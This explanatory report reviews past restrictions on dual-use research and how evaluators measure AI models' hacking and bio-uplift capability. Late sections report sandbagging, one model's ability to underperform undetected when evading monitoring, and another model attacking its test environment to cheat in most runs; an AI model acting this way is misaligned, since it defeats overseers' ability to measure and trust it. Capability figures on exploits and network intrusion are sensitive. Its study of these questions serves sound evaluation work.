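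A comparison with unrestricted countries doesn't help much here, because most countries with suitable laboratories adopted similar precautions. But American government researchers tested one of the feared combinations directly on mice and reported in 1979 that it was less dangerous than the natural virus. As the rules loosened, laboratories did far more experiments with fewer precautions, and still nobody fell ill. The early rules were therefore probably stricter than necessary. They were also a small burden, because the general pause lasted about seven months and the people who wrote the rules revised them as they learned more.

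Asilomar is a much less useful precedent for deliberate misuse. Its organisers left biological warfare off the agenda. The Soviet Union was meanwhile running a secret weapons programme that used genetic engineering, which a voluntary agreement among scientists who published their work could do nothing to stop.

### The bird flu papers

By early 2012, the World Health Organization had confirmed about 600 human infections with H5N1 bird flu since 2003, more than half of them fatal. Nearly all the patients had caught it from birds, and the virus did not spread easily between people. In 2011, a research team in Rotterdam and another in Wisconsin produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Critics feared that one of these viruses might escape, or that someone might use the published methods to make another.

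Neither had happened, but the fear of an accident had some basis. A flu strain that reappeared in 1977 was so similar to its 1950s ancestors that many scientists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

In December 2011, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out of two flu papers the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in the research, which ended up lasting a year. The Dutch government treated the Rotterdam manuscript as a dual-use export and made its lead scientist, Ron Fouchier, apply for a licence before sending it to *Science*. The advisory board changed its mind in March after seeing revised versions, and both papers were published in full by the end of June.

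In October 2014, after a series of accidents in its own laboratories, the American government stopped funding new research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or better at spreading. It also asked scientists already doing such work to pause. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and required a special review for future projects of this kind.

Investigators have traced no outbreak to the two papers. Because the papers were published, this is some evidence that publication was safe, but the evidence is weak. Even if publication had created a 1% chance of a pandemic every year, which would be intolerable, there would still be an 87% chance of getting through 14 years without one.

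People may also have been unable to use the papers. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris argue in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) that discussions of biological weapons pay too much attention to published information and materials and too little to *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside experts. They cite studies in which student teams in a genetic engineering competition had to repeat failed experiments many times, even with help from senior scientists. On this view, censoring a paper does little to stop amateurs, who lack the skill to use it, though it might still hinder a trained virologist who lacks only the method.

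The funding pause is even harder to judge. It covered only work that the American government paid for, so other countries could continue, but accidents of this kind are too rare for a useful comparison between countries over three years. Scientists also still dispute whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, so people disagree about whether research on dangerous viruses has already caused a pandemic.

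### Controls on "intrusion software"

By the time governments agreed to control spyware in 2013, others had already misused it. *Data, Interrupted* (Maurer and Diamond, 2015) recounts that after the Arab Spring uprisings, North American and European companies were found to have sold surveillance technology to security agencies in countries such as Libya and Bahrain. Human rights groups feared that repressive governments would buy more of it to spy on their citizens.

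The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary pact through which member states, 41 at the time, coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its members added tools for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software" to their control list, but not the software itself. Each member then had to write its own rules, and the American draft of May 2015 was much broader. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It also leaned towards refusing licences for zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

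Defenders need to share such exploits too. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by sending the software's maker a working exploit, and the maker may be in another country. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, helped renegotiate the controls. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a criticism of the 2026 export controls on AI models, she says the 2013 wording was so broad that it accidentally covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks.

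Hewlett-Packard withdrew in 2015 from sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan, saying it was too difficult to get licences in time. It would have bought newly discovered flaws there and reported them to the makers to fix. Zerodium, which sells flaws to businesses and governments and does not promise to get them fixed, offered to buy the contestants' discoveries instead. After companies and researchers objected to the American draft, the Commerce Department agreed to rewrite it. Wassenaar's members adopted exemptions for defensive work in December 2017, four years after they had agreed on the controls.

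There is less evidence that the controls hindered the spyware trade. The Italian company Hacking Team promptly announced that it would apply for licences. Gamma, a British-German competitor, opened an office in Switzerland and sought licences there. In 2021, journalists reported that several governments had used Pegasus, a program from the Israeli company NSO Group, to spy on reporters and activists. Israel does not belong to Wassenaar, but its export law refers to the pact's lists. A licence requirement stops a sale only if the government is willing to refuse the licence, and Israel's defence ministry had licensed the Pegasus sales.

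The harm to defenders is fairly well documented, because Hewlett-Packard gave export rules as its reason. However, Maurer and Diamond caution that companies may have been lobbying for more lenient rules. It is unclear whether the controls reduced spying, because governments had little idea which companies were exporting what to whom and so had no baseline for comparison. Requiring companies to report exports would have provided one without delaying repairs.

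### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fluently for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, though nobody outside OpenAI had yet been able to do so.

OpenAI withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, and published a version less than a tenth of that size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Outside researchers used the time to study how convincing people found the text and how easily extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

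In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full version of GPT-2, the computer scientists Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The feared surge in fake news did not follow, and in 2020 OpenAI's much more capable GPT-3 made GPT-2 obsolete.

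This is better evidence of an exaggerated fear than the encryption or bird flu cases offer. Anyone could download the model, and spammers would have had a reason to use it straight away. The evidence is not conclusive, because spammers have no reason to reveal which program wrote a message, and some misuse surely went unnoticed. People have since used more capable text generators for fraud and propaganda, so OpenAI was more wrong about this model than about the kind of harm.

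OpenAI may still have been right to wait. It could not have known in February what had become clear by the end of the year, and delaying a research model by nine months did the public little harm. But many researchers mocked the company for calling its model dangerous, and a false alarm can make people slower to believe later warnings.

### When waiting for proof was costly

In all five of these cases somebody acted, so a reader who saw only these might conclude that early warnings are usually overblown. The sample should also include cases in which people waited too long.

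Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded research organisations that would call for more studies. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The first American regulation, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous". In 1998, the four largest companies settled lawsuits brought by the states, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

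The oil industry also had early warning. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon researchers went on to forecast global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such forecasts were speculative. The British government's Stern Review later estimated that ignoring climate change could cost the world between 5% and 20% of its yearly output, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%.

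Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that in these cases, as in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer, industries facing regulation cast doubt on the risks and said it was too early to act. They quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", alongside a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the company's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

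The similar wording is a reason for suspicion, but it can't show that the people calling for evidence about AI are wrong. People would use the same words about a danger that turned out to be imaginary, and the three researchers chose debates in which the danger was real. Bommasani and colleagues use the same histories but explicitly don't assume that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives. Some AI companies advertise the dangers of their products, which no cigarette maker did.

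Tobacco is also a poor example of potential harm. By 1954, researchers were counting deaths among smokers, so even someone who insists on waiting for actual harm could have supported regulation then. The tobacco case shows that people can set the standard of proof so high that thousands of deaths don't meet it.

Fossil fuels are a closer match for the argument from potential harm, because scientists predicted the damage before they could observe it. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for centuries, so a government that waits for the worst effects can't undo them by closing power stations. But these predictions came from physical models that scientists could check against measured temperatures, while forecasts of how people will misuse AI aren't based on a theory of that quality.

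In both industries, the companies knew more than the public did. A law requiring them to publish their research could have exposed the danger years earlier, and legislators could have passed it without first proving that cigarettes kill. Casper and colleagues therefore think that thin evidence may justify delaying limits on what developers can do with AI, but is a reason to move quickly on requiring them to document and report risks.

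### What makes a precedent relevant to AI

As with comparisons to weapons, an earlier restriction is a useful precedent only if the reasons it worked or failed also apply to AI models. The table compares the five restricted technologies on four features that affect whether those reasons apply. The entries are again rough judgements.

| | Cheap to copy? | Available elsewhere at the time? | Useful for defence? | Harm before the restriction? |
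|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Yes | Partly: many products, few of them convenient | Yes | Little: a few unreadable wiretaps |
| Recombinant DNA | No: it takes a laboratory and skill | Yes, to trained biologists | Partly: it led to new medicines and vaccines | None known |
| Bird flu research | Papers yes, laboratory work no | Partly: a few expert teams | Disputed: perhaps for spotting dangerous strains | None known from these studies |
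| Intrusion software | Yes | Yes, including from countries outside the pact | Yes | Yes: governments spied on critics |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes, after six months | A little: for building detectors | None known |

An open-weight model is most like encryption software, because both can be copied freely. The National Research Council noted in 1996 that a single program taken abroad could be copied without limit. A model that stays on its developer's servers is more like recombinant DNA research in 1974, when only a few laboratories could do the work and they could agree to stop. But the biologists mostly depended on the same public funders and had little money at stake. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so each has more reason to break an agreement.

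If others will soon develop the same capability, a restriction can only delay its spread, and the value of the delay depends on what people do in the meantime. Suppose a developer withholds a hacking model that a rival will match in six months. If hospitals need four months to repair the flaws the model would find, withholding it may prevent most of the attacks. If they need three years, they will have begun the repairs but will still be exposed when the rival's model arrives.

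The intrusion-software controls are the closest precedent for hacking models, because attackers and defenders want the same tools and a badly worded rule can stop the defenders first. Models that could help someone start an epidemic are closer to the bird flu research. A year without reported harm after the release of a spam-writing model is good evidence that it was fairly harmless, since spammers would have tried it within weeks. The same record would be weak evidence that a model that could help cause a pandemic is safe, and by the time better evidence exists, it may be too late to withdraw the model.

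## How to establish what a model can do, from the hacking tests of 2026

OpenAI's false alarm over GPT-2 is a good reason to check what a developer says about the dangers of its own model. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Governments, security companies and independent researchers have since tested the model, so we can compare the claim with their measurements.

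Checking a claim like this takes four steps:

1. Separate the skills it combines.
2. Choose tests that the best models still sometimes fail.
3. Compare the results with those of earlier models and of people.
4. Ask how the tests differ from a real attack.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Finding a vulnerability in software and developing an exploit for it are different skills. Attackers need both, but defenders mostly need the first, since they can repair a flaw without exploiting it.

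Anthropic worried most about exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos could turn flaws into the parts of an exploit and join those parts into a complete attack. Testers can measure this skill alone by giving a model flaws that are already known, as Anthropic did with flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

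Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure they could cause, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 got past level 2 only once, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten fully updated programs. The models had to find the flaws as well as exploit them, so this test doesn't measure the two skills separately.

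The differences are large, but Anthropic designed the tests, ran them and sells the model, so results from outsiders count for more.

### A simulated attack on a company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos a set of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Each task tests a skill in isolation, but an attack on a company may need dozens of steps across many computers.

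AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to bring under full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the attempts were independent, 3 successes in 10 would fit any true rate from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which succeeded 6 times in 10 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). That fits any rate from 26% to 88%, so these counts alone don't establish that the newer version was better.

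The newer version of Mythos also completed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had never finished it, but AISI had warned against concluding that Mythos was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, even after earlier failures, which may have many causes.

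A 30% success rate is more dangerous than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying, because 12 independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Some tests count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a dozen or more attempts, and others allow only one attempt, so the same model could score 30% or 99%. But a real company's security staff might notice the first failed attempt.

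The Last Ones had no security staff or common defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Whether Mythos was a jump

The research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence. It combines about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The trend would have predicted a model this capable in about November 2026. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that some people considered just as good, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

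Epoch AI gives two reasons why people had disagreed about GPT-5.5 and Mythos. Some were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos, which was about as good. Others relied on tests that both models nearly always passed, so the results couldn't show which was better. Newer and harder tests showed a clear gap.

The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. ExploitGym, one of the newer tests, contains 898 real flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% of them can lead to the result the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum score. A model that exploited half the flaws would have a raw score of 50%, which is 77% of that maximum.

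The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that the latest models are a sudden jump. It cites an early 2025 forecast that scores on a software engineering test would reach 87% a year later, which proved roughly right. But writing exploits is a different skill, so it could have jumped even if software engineering improved steadily.

Comparisons with people are weaker evidence. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its shorter tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. But AISI had timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time, so the test could show that Mythos was well ahead of the earlier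 trend but not how far ahead.

### More skill or more searching

A model's ability to find flaws is harder to measure, because by June 2026 the best models scored near the maximum on every public test of it. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

This could be the result of more searching, and doesn't prove that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million of free use of its models to search for them, and OpenAI had a similar programme. Suppose a company spends £10,000 a month on searches and finds 10 flaws. With a new model, it spends £36,000 a month and finds 36. The count has risen by 260%, but each flaw still costs £1,000 to find, so these figures are no evidence that the new model is better.

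To isolate the model's skill, a tester would have to give an old model and a new one the same code, budget and human help. Firefox's record of security fixes is a rough approximation of that comparison. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, estimates that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 security flaws a month in 2025. They fixed about 65 a month in February and March 2026, using Opus 4.6 and new software to direct the search. In April they fixed 423, of which Mythos had found well over 200. Wiblin concludes that both the software and the model made a large difference, though the estimate doesn't adjust for how much the developers spent.

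The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws in its products instead of the usual 5 to 10 a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The company used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the total doesn't show how much Mythos contributed.

Older models may also have been able to find some of the flaws that made Mythos famous. The security startup AISLE said that even small open-weight models could recognise several of them. But recognising a flaw that someone else has found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Wiblin points out that one of these flaws had gone undetected for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD, whose code is heavily reviewed.

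### One flaw in curl

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, reported only one vulnerability in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Epoch AI describes the flaw as low-severity and counts four false positives, which are reported vulnerabilities that turned out not to be real.

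Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. In a passage reproduced on bubbles.town, he concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing", though the model might be "a little bit better".

Experts have checked curl's code more thoroughly than almost any other, and its developers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos found only one vulnerability in it, which suggests that the earlier tools were good and had left little to find. OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* notes that those tools had found more flaws in curl than Mythos did, but they searched first, when there were more flaws to find. Mythos might have done much better than the older tools on a program that nobody had searched.

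A false positive rate depends on how many real flaws there are to find. Four of Mythos's five reports on curl were wrong, while Palo Alto Networks had a false positive rate of about 30%. If Mythos had produced the same four false alarms in a program where it also found 16 real flaws, only 20% of its reports would have been wrong. Curl's developers remarked on how few false positives there were. Epoch AI thinks the drop in false alarms is Mythos's biggest improvement over earlier models at finding flaws, because it saves the people who check the reports a lot of time.

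### Sceptics and supporters

Many security professionals agreed that Mythos was an improvement but thought the alarm was excessive. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, called it "a real technical advance" but told Reuters that the response went beyond what anyone knew about how the model would perform outside tests (*Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, Insurance Journal, 2026). An experienced researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more flaws than people could deal with "for months if not years". On this view, the bottleneck is checking and repairing flaws.

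Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, described Mythos in April as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but later withdrew the phrase. Anthropic had not shown that Mythos could break into fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux computers, and only the most capable governments' hackers are known to have broken into iPhones remotely. A model that finds a serious flaw in a system may still be unable to combine enough flaws to get in.

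But Wiblin defended the alarm itself. He argued that if GPT-5.5 or older models could do much the same, that is more worrying, because it means dangerous abilities are spreading faster. Society's response should depend on what the models can do and how fast they are improving, whichever company's model came first.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The curl result is evidence against the claim that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws, but it isn't evidence that AI is bad at finding them, and may even show that AI was already good at it. Someone deciding whether to restrict Mythos alone needs to know how it compares with the models people can already use, but how well it finds flaws matters more than that comparison in deciding whether hospitals should repair their software faster.

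### Why scores can be too low

A test measures what a model does with the time, instructions and tools it gets. AISI limited each of its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) to compare models over several years. It acknowledges that this limit understates what recent models can do. On the simulated networks it allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its first two simulations, found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps to an attack, with no observed plateau.

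Weak instructions lower scores too. The anonymous researcher with early access to Mythos said it found more with simple prompts, whereas earlier models needed detailed and complicated ones. A test that gives every model the same simple prompt may therefore exaggerate the difference in what they can do for an expert, though it would still show that the new model is easier to use.

Refusals also make a model look less capable than it is, so AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking in its latest tests. The results show what the models can do and what help someone might get by defeating those safeguards, but not what help an ordinary customer gets.

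A model might also notice that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done so unprompted. But if a future model scores surprisingly badly on a hacking test, its developer will find it harder to establish that the model lacks the skill.

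### Why scores can be too high

The most common reason is that the test target is easier to attack than a real system. Testers often remove protections, either to study one skill or because the protections interfere with the test. ExploitGym, for example, switches off standard defences. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on current software and hardware, and the model took control of part of a common browser. But Irregular had disabled the browser's sandbox, which confines a successful attack, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

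Models may also have seen a test's answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company worried about such contamination and built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public between June and August. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score on the new version as 39%. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, because the recent flaws may be harder. During the new test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it can't have memorised.

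Some models cheat on hacking tests. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, tried to in 56% of runs without its safeguards, while Astra never did. A model that steals the answers has some hacking skill, but its score no longer measures the skill the testers had in mind.

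### The newest models

By December 2026, Mythos Preview was no longer the best hacking model outsiders had tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built to be much harder than The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did the same in all 11 attempts it completed, and a technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time or better prompts.

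| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Planted by the testers | None planted |
| Security software | Little or none | Automated protection |
| Staff responding to the attack | None | None |
| Starting point | Inside the network | Meant to be outside, but an error gave the models more access |
| Best result | 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, newer version) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

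Having no planted route is an important improvement, because the models had to find a way in that the designers didn't know about. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several limits of this result that AISI acknowledged. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. The set-up error also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are better evidence than 3 in 10, but they are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, and they apply only to this network.

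Press coverage of such results tends to lead with the most impressive number. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run. That run cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, still far less than a skilled person would charge for two days' work. AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

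Tests on real products had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Both did better on challenges labelled "Hard" than on those labelled "Medium", so these predicted difficulty levels are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for AI. Astra was also hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection (52% against 51%), a skill that neither of AISI's simulations tested.

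Irregular also reports that Astra did not succeed against any "fully hardened" target, but OpenAI says that Astra broke through a "hardened" browser and operating system in tests led by experts. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical", the highest level on its scale. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", so knowing which protections were switched on is more useful than the label.

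One of Irregular's older tests, a set of long, multi-stage attacks, allows a rough comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI lists scores of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 59%.

Models that anyone can download are some months behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security than AISI's first ones. The two performed about equally well, but neither completed AISI's hardest simulation. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 was released.

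The model worked alone in all of AISI's simulations. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, who might do better or worse than the model on its own.

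## How to establish what people can do with a model, from trials in biology and persuasion

A model can attack a simulated company by itself, as one did in AISI's tests, because the whole attack takes place in software. But growing a virus requires someone to handle the cells and work the equipment, so in biology a model is dangerous mainly through the people it helps. Its score on a test doesn't show how much it helps them.

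Those scores were already high in 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But people may fail to put a model's knowledge to use. A man with a flooded kitchen and a master plumber on the phone may describe the leak badly, misunderstand the advice or break the pipe while following it, and testing the plumber would reveal none of these problems.

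The best way to measure uplift over the tools people already had is a randomised trial, much like a trial of a new drug:

1. Recruit people like the ones who cause concern, such as novices.
2. Draw lots to decide who gets the AI and who gets only the internet.
3. Give both groups the same tasks, equipment and time.
4. Ask someone who doesn't know which group produced each result to judge it.
5. Compare how many people in each group succeed.

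If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might choose the one with AI, and they would probably have done better even without it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an experiment measured and what claims that supports.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

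Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The AI group could use the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. The internet group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, but no AI tools. Neither group could ask outsiders for help.

The five tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers decided in advance to use success at all three "core" tasks as the main measure, since anyone who failed one of them would fail to make a virus. The figures below for each task come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

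| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it succeeded at all three core tasks. None of these nine had made a virus from start to finish, because they did the tasks separately, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

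The AI group had its largest lead at keeping cells alive, succeeding about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group managed this task, compared with 63% of the internet group. If AI had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. But the researchers tested several tasks and counted the participants in two ways, so one such result is not very surprising. Leaving out people who dropped out can also make the groups less alike than they were after random assignment.

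Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the first into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the 22 comparisons are not independent. They still suggest that AI helped people start the work and get further with it, even when they failed in the end.

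### What "no significant difference" means

Too few people finished for the main result to prove that AI doesn't help novices make viruses. Dividing the 5.2% completion rate with AI by the 6.6% rate without it gives a *risk ratio* of 0.79, so people with AI were about a fifth less likely to finish. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have appeared to help.

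The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making novices about a quarter as likely to finish or more than two and a half times as likely.

Interpreting a trial that found no effect requires knowing what size of effect it could have detected. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the true rates were much lower than they or outside forecasters expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

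The researchers therefore made a second estimate, which combined the results of all five tasks. It assumes that results on each task are informative about the others, so it can use data from the many people who succeeded at one task but did not complete all three. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and the estimated probability that AI helped at all is 78%. The new ratio is probably a better guess than 0.79, but it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would provide, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

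The trial is therefore very good evidence against a huge benefit and fairly good evidence against a threefold one, but no evidence against a modest one. If AI had made novices ten times as likely to finish, about 50 people in the AI group would have succeeded, but only four did. These conclusions apply to the models of mid-2025 and to people like the participants, who were mostly students paid by the hour. Someone determined to hurt people might try harder, get help from a friend or spend longer than eight weeks.

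A positive result can also be weak evidence, as a much smaller trial shows. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial doesn't show what they could have done without that help.

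The Los Alamos team concluded that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and record in detail where people succeed and fail. This is sensible for a study of ten people. But a government can't learn from a detailed record of ten people whether a model makes success 1.3 or 3 times as likely, and it might need quite different measures in each case.

### Larger gains on a computer

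*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a desk. Novices answered difficult biology questions and solved design and programming problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so people with AI were right about three and a half times as often, but still wrong more than four times out of five.

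Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had experts' scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts without AI scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the question-and-answer tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Only another 47 people, who mostly did one programming or design task each, were randomly assigned. An effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a different ten people might have produced a noticeably different figure.

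The difference between the two studies has several possible causes. The most obvious is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, such as how to tell a healthy cell from a dying one, which written answers convey poorly. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. While preparing the Los Alamos trial, the team tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have.

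Many people also used the models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment may reveal more than a novice's description. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On one test of molecular biology, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using AI scored 25%. Some people evidently asked for the wrong thing or overruled a correct answer. The same models could therefore provide more uplift than these trials found as users become more skilled.

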